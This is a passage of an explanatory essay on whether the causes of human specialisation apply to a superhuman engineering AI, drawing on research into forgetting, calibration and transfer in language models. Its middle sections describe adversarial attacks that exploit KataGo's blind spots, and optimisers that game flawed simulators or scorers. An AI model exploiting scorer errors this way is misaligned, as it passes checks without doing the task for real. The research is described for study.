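Years of experience don't always produce skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to forecast events over roughly two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The forecasters gave more than 80,000 probabilities in total, covering several possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, grow more slowly or stay on course.

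The experts in Tetlock's study were not much more accurate than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and were less accurate than simple statistical rules that extrapolated recent trends. They were hardly better within their own specialities than well-informed people from other fields. The questions were difficult and concerned distant events, so the results would be a poor guide to how well an engineer can predict the stress in a beam.

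In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting meets neither very well.

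A single engineer can get quick, clear feedback on one task and slow, unclear feedback on another. The engineer can test a wing shape in a simulator and see the result the same day. But an estimate of how many hypersonic airliners the world will buy might take fifteen years to check, and a recession in that time could make the result hard to interpret. After thirty years in the job, the engineer could have excellent intuitions about wings and poor ones about customers.

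Both kinds of intuition can feel equally certain. Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, and that people who are skilled at some tasks may not notice when they have moved on to others where they have no skill. Tetlock found that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident. There is less direct evidence about specialists who stray far outside their profession, so misplaced confidence is a less certain cause than poor feedback. It would add to the other limits because people who don't notice a gap in their knowledge have no reason to ask for help.

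### Years of study and growing teams

Even if everything a person learned transferred perfectly, there would still be too much to learn. Gobet and Simon repeat a well-known estimate that high-level expertise takes 10,000 hours of intense practice and study, or about ten years. The figure is rough and varies a good deal between people and fields. If aerodynamics, structures, propulsion and control each took ten years, a person who studied them one after another would need forty years to become expert in all four. Overlap would shorten this, since all four rely on much of the same mathematics.

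Specialists also forget. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much less work it took to learn them again. After a day he saved about a third of the original effort, and after a month about a fifth. He tested only himself, and meaningful knowledge lasts longer than nonsense. Still, under American aviation rules, pilots can't carry passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous ninety days. Someone who spent ten years on engines would have to keep working on wings to stay equally good at wings.

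The amount to learn is growing too. Wilbur and Orville Wright designed and flew the first successful aeroplane in 1903 with one mechanic to build the engine. A team that small could not design and build a modern airliner. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. People can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues who know the rest.

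Jones found signs of both in American patent records. Each decade, inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to move from one technical field to another between patents. Other changes could account for part of this. For example, firms may have become more generous about naming people on patents, and students may stay longer at university because employers demand degrees. But all three trends together are hard to explain without some increase in the burden of knowledge.

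Teams let people combine expertise that no individual has, but they have to spend time communicating. In a team of *n* people, the number of possible pairs is:

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Six specialists make 15 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and sixty make 1,770. Managers avoid most of these conversations by dividing the work, but the wing team and the engine team still have to agree on where the engine goes. The need for such agreement is probably one reason why the design engineers whom Robinson prompted once an hour spent so much of their time exchanging information.

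### People who are good at many things

Even so, ability in one field is related to ability in another. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth cited unpublished research on Columbia University students that found no considerable correlation between different mental tests. But three years later, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and a great deal of later testing has supported him. People who score above average on vocabulary, for example, also tend to do so on spatial puzzles and mental arithmetic.

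Psychologists summarise this pattern with the g factor, a statistical measure of what the tests have in common. In the simplest model, a person's score on each test is partly due to g and partly due to something specific to the test:

score = (loading × g) + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.49, so people who scored one standard deviation above average on one would average about half a standard deviation above average on the other. Across a varied set of tests, g often accounts for about 40% to 50% of the differences in scores.

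Experts fit this pattern to some extent. In 1996 Gobet and Simon reported that the few available studies showed no general cognitive advantage for chess players. By 2017 there was much more evidence, and Sala and Gobet estimated that chess players were about half a standard deviation above other people in overall cognitive ability. Stronger players also tended to score higher than weaker ones. So the usual view that specialists are no better than anyone else outside their field is a little too harsh.

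The g factor is compatible with weak transfer, because a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that training one improves the other. Sala and Gobet think that cleverer people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, not that chess makes them cleverer. General cognitive ability predicts success at school and at work, so people with a lot of it can probably learn a second profession more easily, but even a brilliant wing designer would have to study medicine to become a safe surgeon.

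A few people do reach the top of several fields, so mastering one field doesn't make a person incapable of mastering another. Herbert Simon, who worked on both of the chess-memory studies, shared the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. John von Neumann did important work in pure mathematics, quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design.

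People who excel in several fields are rare, and their fields often have a lot in common. Much of Simon's work in economics, computing and psychology concerned how a decision-maker with limited time and information finds a good enough answer. Von Neumann used advanced mathematics in all of his fields. Transfer of the knowledge and skills these fields share would help explain both careers, along with exceptional ability and decades of work.

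### Seven causes of human specialisation

Whether each cause applies to a machine has to be checked separately, since some depend on features of human life that a machine may not share. For a human aircraft engineer, they work as follows:

1. Learning time: each field takes years to master, and a career has room for only a few.
2. Forgetting and limited memory: skill with wings fades during a decade spent on engines, and the engineer can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once.
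3. Field-bound patterns: the airflow patterns that an aerodynamicist recognises at a glance hardly ever occur in a contract or an X-ray.
4. Fixation: a design that has worked on every previous aircraft comes to mind first and makes a better one harder to see.
5. Poor feedback: the engineer learns quickly from simulated wings, but slowly or not at all from sales forecasts.
6. Costly communication between specialists: whatever one engineer doesn't know has to come from someone else, in meetings and documents that take time and leave things out.
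7. Misplaced confidence outside the field: the engineer feels as sure about customers as about wings, and so doesn't ask anyone who knows better.

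## Checking which of those causes apply to a machine

A machine doesn't retire after forty years, and its developers can copy everything it has learned onto another computer. Some of the seven causes should therefore be much weaker for an engineering superintelligence than for an engineer. Others come from the work itself, since a test flight takes just as long whether a person or a machine designed the aircraft.

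### Learning time

*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reprinted by the research group AI Impacts, lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over human ones. Speed is the most obvious. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor goes through about two billion cycles. But a large language model does billions of calculations to produce a single word, so having parts that are ten million times faster than neurons doesn't make it ten million times quicker than a person at designing a wing.

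Copying does more to shorten learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person needs ten years to master each of five fields: aerodynamics, structures, propulsion, control and materials. Suppose also that a developer can train one system in all five in a single year, and that installing each copy takes an hour. The time needed to produce *N* designers who have mastered everything is then:

people: 50 × *N* years of study

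machines: 1 year of training + *N* hours of copying

A thousand such people would need a combined 50,000 years of study, and each would be about seventy by the end. A thousand copies of the system would be ready in under fourteen months, even if the developer installed them one at a time. The actual training time might be three months or three years, but the developer has to train the system only once.

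Bostrom also points out that developers can change one part of a digital mind to see whether the results improve. If the results get worse, the developers can go back to a saved version, which an engineer who has spent two years on a useless course can't do.

Training still takes an enormous amount of work. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip, or about 41 years. KataGo's developers shortened this by running many chips at once. Machines also tend to need far more practice than people. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

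Learning time almost disappears as a limit when a system can practise quickly and on many computers at once, as it can in Go or with simulated airflow. The limit shrinks much less for skills that depend on watching real aircraft age.

### Communication between specialists

A single system needs no meetings between a wing team and an engine team. If the work were too much for one copy, many could divide it. Bostrom suggests that they could also share memories. A billion copies might synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned. Copies with the same goal would avoid the rivalries that slow down human organisations.

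Bostrom adds that machines could share memories directly only if they used a common format. Today, if a developer fine-tunes one copy of a language model on engine design, every other copy of that model can use the resulting file of weight changes. A model with different weights can't use the file, so two different models have to exchange text, much as people do.

Language models that work together by exchanging text have some of the same problems as human engineering teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of language models working in teams and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. In some cases, agents left out information that other agents needed or ignored what another agent had told them.

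Copies also lack variety. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that a group often thinks better than one person because its members have different knowledge and approaches, although one fast system might try several approaches in turn. If one copy miscalculates the heat on the aircraft's nose, a second copy checking the work may well make the same mistake. Using another company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

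### Forgetting and limited memory

A neural network with fixed weights doesn't lose skills through disuse. A system that learned to design wings and then did nothing for ten years would be exactly as good at it as before, unlike a pilot who has not flown for ninety days. But training the system on something else can wipe out the old skill very quickly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

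A network can lose an old skill while learning a new one because it stores both in the same weights. If a network that designs wings is then trained on engines, the training adjusts every weight to improve the engine designs, without checking whether the wing designs also depended on that weight. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this kind of loss in 1989 with a small network that learned addition. They taught it 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 6, until it got them all right, and then 17 sums involving two. After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly.

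The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to mix the subjects. If each round of training includes examples about both wings and engines, any change that makes the network worse at wings produces errors, which training then corrects. This is how large language models can learn law, chemistry and French together. Forgetting therefore comes from learning subjects one after another, and doesn't prevent one network from having many skills.

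Mixing is expensive when the old training data is enormous, and impossible when it is no longer available. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2017, which protects the weights that matter most to the old skill. For a system that already knows wings and is learning engines, training tries to minimise:

total error = error on engines + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ *Fᵢ* × (*wᵢ* − *vᵢ*)²

Here *vᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the system learned to design wings, *wᵢ* is its value now, and *Fᵢ* measures how much the wing designs depend on it. The more important a weight is, the more a change to it adds to the total. λ sets the strength of the protection. If λ is too low, the system forgets how to design wings, and if λ is too high, it can't learn to design engines.

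Results from 2025 suggest that ordinary training methods still cause severe forgetting, but that better methods can greatly reduce it. Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then tested it on trivia questions it had previously answered well. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% when they trained only a small add-on to the network, and by 11% when they changed only the few memory slots that the new facts used most. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found the same year that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, even when both teach the new task equally well.

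Researchers were still working on forgetting in 2026. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) compares forgetting across twenty leading models and, in the models with public weights, traces it to particular layers, though the finding needs independent confirmation. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) considers self-generated replay, in which a model generates practice examples of its old skills. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites FOREVER, a method that bases its replay of old material on a forgetting curve like the one Ebbinghaus measured in himself.

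Networks that keep learning can also become worse at learning. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy reached up to 89% on early tasks but was only 77% by the last, about what a much simpler network could achieve. Training a fresh network avoids this but means starting again.

Developers can always go back to a saved version of a model, so no skill is permanently lost. But if the saved version is expert in wings and the new one in engines, the developers have two specialist models that need to exchange information.

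Bostrom also expects machines to have much larger working memories than people. Language models can already take in hundreds of pages at a time, although they don't use all of them equally well. In *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that they became less reliable as the text got longer. Even so, a system that can look through an aircraft's whole specification at once has a large advantage over someone who has to keep turning back to earlier pages.

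### Patterns that belong to one field

Knowing about airflow doesn't help a machine read contracts any more than it helps a person. But a machine can learn the patterns of several fields if developers train it on all of them, while a person rarely has time to learn more than two or three.

Some of Bostrom's reasoning suggests that machines could gain from being more specialised than people. Human vision seems effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, but engineers have to think about stress and heat with what Bostrom calls "clunky general-purpose cognition". A machine could have an engineering module that worked as easily as sight, which might make it a far better aircraft designer without making it better at anything else.

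Patterns can also fail within the field where a system learned them, as KataGo's opponents discovered.

### How a superhuman Go program lost to weak play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. It also searches ahead, and its strength depends partly on how many positions it examines before each move.

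Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that plays brilliantly on average might still make disastrous mistakes. They trained a second program, the attacker, to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run any position through KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

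A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass too early. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo then got no points for those areas. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and give KataGo the points, so these wins are weak evidence that KataGo plays badly. When the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

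They then trained another attacker against the corrected program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

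For most of a game it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The attacker is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would hardly ever lose.

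### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first was the one KataGo's developers had made themselves, which by then had been running for longer. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of network.

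The new network was a test of whether KataGo's convolutional design caused its losses to rings. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, so it might be bad at noticing that a long chain of stones joins up with itself. The new network was a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but still lost to rings.

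The table gives win rates for attackers that the researchers trained or retrained against each version. Most of the figures come from Wang and colleagues and from Tseng and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 work.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair to its training | 4,096 | 97% |
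| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice against newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each repaired version of KataGo could beat the attacks it had practised against, and new attacks took more computing to find. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. But other attackers still won often against much deeper searches, and another found a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't legally recapture.

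A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, who says he is a KataGo developer, attributes the program's trouble with rings to too little practice. Rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, and they can vary in countless ways, including their size, how firmly the stones connect and what is inside them. What KataGo learns about other groups doesn't seem to carry over. The two-stone gift probably has a different cause, because it depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions that almost never matters in ordinary games.

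People can also beat KataGo without such tricks if they start with an advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it 2–1 in July 2026 after months of studying its play. He had a two-stone head start, though some analysts had thought he might need six. In the deciding game, his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best humans may be smaller than those analysts believed, but it is not another example of a blind spot.

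### KataGo compared with chess masters

The strong chess players who missed a short win because a familiar one came to mind made a mistake somewhat like KataGo's. Their habits nearly always worked but hid an exception, and much the same is true of KataGo's methods for judging groups of stones.

The two cases have little else in common. The chess players could find the shorter win once researchers had blocked the familiar one, so they already knew enough to solve the problem, but KataGo appears never to have learned how rings work. Grandmasters were also much less affected than weaker players, whereas KataGo lost despite being far stronger than any human.

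The remedies differ as well. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a beginner to defend against rings. KataGo was trained on thousands of examples but kept losing to variations that people barely notice.

Copying makes the machine's weakness more serious because every copy of KataGo has the same blind spot, whereas one grandmaster's blind spot may not be shared by others. An opponent can practise against a private copy until the attack works. The weakness also appeared in other Go programs, although the attacker, trained only against KataGo, beat Leela Zero in just 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%.

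Language models make mistakes that look more like human fixation. Jonathan Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote medical questions that resemble textbook cases but contain a detail that changes the answer. The leading models of the time often gave the textbook answer and did worse than doctors, though newer models may do better.

An engineering system can be vulnerable to this kind of attack even though an aircraft designer has no opponent. A program that searches through thousands of designs for the highest score can find ones that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

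### Slow tests and imperfect simulators

Some feedback is slow because physical tests take time. The American X-51A, an experimental hypersonic craft, flew four times between 2010 and 2013. On the third flight, a control fin failed before the main engine could start, so engineers learned almost nothing new about the engine. A designer who thought a million times faster would still have had only those four flights to learn from.

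Suppose that a hypersonic airliner takes four years to design and then six years to test. If a system did the design work a thousand times faster, the speed-up for the whole project would be:

(4 + 6) ÷ (4/1,000 + 6) ≈ 1.7

The design would take about a day and a half, followed by a six-year wait. A superhuman designer could shorten the testing by choosing more informative tests or running several at once. But it would still need about five years to find out how a seal behaves after five years of use, unless it knew a reliable way to age seals faster.

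Simulators can replace some tests, but they simplify the physics. Fully simulating the turbulent air around a whole airliner would take far more computing than anyone has, so engineers use approximate formulas for the smaller swirls. At hypersonic speeds, turbulent flow can heat a vehicle's skin several times as much as smooth flow, and it is hard to predict where the flow will become turbulent. Engineers could use past test data to correct the formulas, but there have been few hypersonic flights and much of the data is secret.

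Searching through more designs can make a simulator overestimate the chosen design by more. Suppose that every panel design would survive sixty minutes of heat, but the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five minutes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten designs will appear to survive for about 68 minutes, and the best of 10,000 for about 79. The search has only picked the design whose survival time the simulator overestimated most. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

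Errors in simulators are often systematic, and a search can learn to produce them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects examples. In one from the late 1990s, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary program to write software that would stop a landing aircraft with as little strain as possible. The program soon produced solutions that scored almost perfectly by applying a force too large for the computer to store, which would have destroyed a real aircraft but which the simulator recorded as zero.

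Feldt's error was easy to fix once he noticed it, but a superhuman system might exploit errors too subtle for anyone to spot by looking at the design.

Real tests can correct a simulator if they are cheap and quick enough. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly in a simulator they had adjusted using data from real flights. It won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. A crash costs a drone team a few hundred dollars and delays it by an afternoon, but hypersonic test vehicles cost millions of dollars and take months to build.

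Machines have an advantage in forecasting because a developer can test a system on thousands of old forecasts whose outcomes are known, as long as the system hasn't already read about those outcomes. This testing could improve the system's judgement about markets in general. But there has never been a market for hypersonic airliners, so a forecast of how many the world will buy would still take years to check.

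### Confidence outside the field

A system could avoid many of these errors by detecting when a problem is beyond its competence. Researchers test this by comparing its stated confidence with its results. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. KataGo was badly calibrated for rings of stones, even though they are part of Go.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can be well calibrated on familiar kinds of question. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions were useful and partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models' stated confidence matched their results less well on those tasks. An engineering system might therefore judge how likely it is to be right about wings much better than it does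 for contracts.

More recent tests show large differences between models. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models gain a point for a right answer, lose one for a wrong answer and score nothing if they decline to answer. Only three models in the original study scored above zero, and the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The top models in the six broad subject areas came from three companies, so a good overall score is a poor guide to which model to trust on engineering.

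Much of this overconfidence comes from how developers train and test models. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing always pays. Suppose that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *c* points. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0

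With no penalty for a wrong answer, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, but with a three-point penalty, a guess is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong. The newer one declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while answering almost the same share correctly. So developers can make a model give far fewer wrong answers without making it more knowledgeable.

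Specialist systems may have no way to decline to answer. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a leading image classifier labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. A network that sorts every picture into one of a thousand categories has to pick one, even if the picture shows nothing. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, though it may miss some. AlphaFold does better within its own field by estimating how reliable each part of a predicted protein structure is.

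Few of these measurements involve engineering design, where a system may have to judge whether a whole aircraft lies outside its experience. This is one reason the evidence is stronger for some of the verdicts below than for others.

| Cause of human specialisation | Verdict for a machine | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time | Almost disappears where practice is fast and can run on many computers at once | Strong for games, weak for skills that need years of physical experience |
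| Forgetting and limited memory | Takes a new form: skills don't fade, but new training can overwrite them | Strong, from experiments since 1989 |
| Field-bound patterns | Stays, although one machine can store the patterns of many fields | Moderate |
| Fixation | Takes a new form: blind spots that every copy shares | Strong for Go, weak for engineering |
| Poor feedback | Stays wherever the work depends on slow tests or imperfect simulators | Strong |
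| Costly communication | Weakens between copies, but stays between different systems | Moderate, and partly based on argument |
| Misplaced confidence outside the field | Stays, but depends heavily on training | Moderate for factual questions, weak for design |

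## Measuring whether skill in one field carries over to others

A general learning method can produce skills that stay within one field, as AlphaZero's did. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned chess, shogi and Go with the same network design and almost the same settings, given no knowledge of any game beyond its rules. But each game had its own network, trained from random weights.

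With 5,000 chips generating practice games, AlphaZero's chess network overtook Stockfish in four hours, and its shogi network overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, in less than two. In 100-game matches after full training, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. This skill did not carry over to other games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. It would need new inputs and outputs to play Go at all, because the board and moves are different.

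A network trained on chess might learn shogi faster than one starting from random weights, as a human chess player might, but Silver and colleagues didn't test this.

### How to test for transfer

Transfer is easier to measure in a language model, because the same network can attempt questions in any field. Suppose a developer takes a general model, trains it further on aircraft design, and wants to know what this does to its other abilities. A fair test has five steps:

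1. Test the model before the extra training, on aircraft design, on near fields such as racing cars, and on far fields such as contracts and medicine.
2. Train one copy on aircraft design.
3. Train other copies of the original model directly on each of the other fields, using the same amount of training.
4. Give every copy the same tests again, under the same conditions.
5. Repeat the training several times, since scores vary by chance from one run to the next.

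The third step matters because a gain means little on its own. Six extra points on a law test would be impressive if a whole course in law added only seven, and disappointing if it added forty. The transfer ratio takes this into account:

transfer ratio = (gain in the target field from training in the source field) ÷ (gain in the target field from the same amount of direct training)

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of reading contracts. Training in aircraft design raises the score to 46, while the same amount of training in contracts raises it to 60. The ratio of the gains is (46 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.3. The table adds other fields, also with invented scores.

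| Test | Before | After aircraft training | After equal direct training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing-car aerodynamics | 50 | 66 | 70 | 0.8 |
| Programming | 45 | 57 | 69 | 0.5 |
| Reading contracts | 40 | 46 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Medical diagnosis | 55 | 53 | 75 | −0.1 |

A ratio of 1 means aircraft training helped as much as direct training, and a ratio below zero means negative transfer. The ratio can differ by direction, so training on contracts might help less with aircraft than the reverse. It is also sensitive to small errors. If each gain in the contracts example could be wrong by two points, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.18 (4 ÷ 22) to 0.44 (8 ÷ 18). The ratio is almost meaningless when direct training hardly helps.

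The ratio also doesn't measure any effect on learning speed. To measure that, the developer could train both the original model and the aircraft designer on contracts and compare how many examples each needs to reach a score of 60.

### Leaked questions, borrowed tools and other false gains

A model can improve on a test because its training included the questions. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, removed overlaps between their training data and their tests, but this is hard to do for all of a model's pretraining data. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that a weak model matched the answer key more often than a strong one on some of the questions they were preparing for training. The key was often wrong in these cases, and they suspected that the weak model had memorised the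 faulty answers. Questions written after training has finished are the least likely to have leaked.

Gains from outside tools can also be mistaken for transfer. If the aircraft-design model can search the web during a law test and the original model can't, the comparison measures the search engine as well as the network. Every copy should have the same tools, or none.

Another control is to train a copy of the model on something that shouldn't help. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on artificial reasoning problems improved performance on other tasks. With the same training budget, rewards unrelated to correctness didn't produce this improvement. Training a model to imitate correct proofs didn't either, although that model did learn the original problems.

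The developer also has to choose enough tests, and they need to be varied even within programming, which sounds like one field. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that a few benchmarks chosen to suit a training method can't show whether the model has improved at programming in general or only at the tasks in those benchmarks.

It is also not obvious which fields are near each other. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. Sharing a method helped more in all 40 comparisons. If this holds beyond mathematics, a field that uses the same methods as aircraft design could be nearer to it than a field with a similar topic. For example, the vibrations of a wing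 and the oscillations of an electrical circuit can obey the same equations.

### What mathematical training does to other abilities

Mathematics is a popular field for these experiments because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields.

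These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores out of 100.

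| Tests | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning: science, programming, planning and healthcare | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

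Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning seriously damaged abilities that had little to do with reasoning. The score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Huan and colleagues compared the network's internal activity and choice of words before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning changed both much less than supervised fine-tuning did. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

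The gains in other reasoning are less secure because most of them came from a single planning test, ACPBench, where the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained the same starting model on mathematics problems from the same collection. Their trained model scored 66.1 on ACPBench, close to the earlier result, but they measured the starting model at 54.3 rather than 10.7. The starting model may have known many of the answers but given them in a form that Huan and colleagues' scoring didn't accept. With 54.3 as the starting score, the average gain in other reasoning would fall from about 21 points to about 10 for reinforcement learning, and from about 15 to about 4 for supervised fine-tuning.

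Huan and colleagues also calculated a "Transferability Index", which divides the average percentage gain outside mathematics by the percentage gain in mathematics. It differs from the transfer ratio because it involves no direct training in the other fields, and it can be misleading. They used supervised fine-tuning to make two versions of a model, one trained on solutions with long reasoning and the other on shorter solutions. The two versions averaged 45.3 and 45.2 on other reasoning tasks, but their indices were 69 and 742. The version trained on shorter solutions had the higher index mainly because it had improved very little in mathematics.

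### Longer training and other models

Supervised fine-tuning appeared to transfer better when it ran for longer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model for one pass over about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions and found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. Training then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. The programming score rose from 37.5 to 55.1, and the instruction-following score from 64.2 to 68.9.

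Ren and colleagues also trained a copy on about 20,000 worked programming solutions, which makes it possible to calculate transfer ratios in both directions:

mathematics to programming: (55.1 − 37.5) ÷ (66.9 − 37.5) ≈ 0.60

programming to mathematics: (60.3 − 14.7) ÷ (66.0 − 14.7) ≈ 0.89

These are high, but the two sets of solutions came from different sources and may have differed in quality. The mathematics test also had only 30 problems, all from the 2024 AIME competition.

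Part of the skill that carried over was probably a set of general working habits. Ren and colleagues trained another copy of the model on long solutions to Countdown, a simple game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score on the mathematics competition rose from 14.7 to 41.7, and its programming score from 37.5 to 43.8. Training on real mathematics solutions without the long reasoning raised the competition score only to 17.0. The long solutions include habits that are useful in many fields, such as checking a result and giving up on a method that isn't working. Weaker models gained much less from the same solutions, and may have copied their length without learning the habits.

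Similarly, an engineering system that learned from aircraft design to check its assumptions might read contracts a little more carefully, but it would still have to learn contract law.

Reinforcement learning proved less dependable than it had seemed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used it to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

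| Test | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
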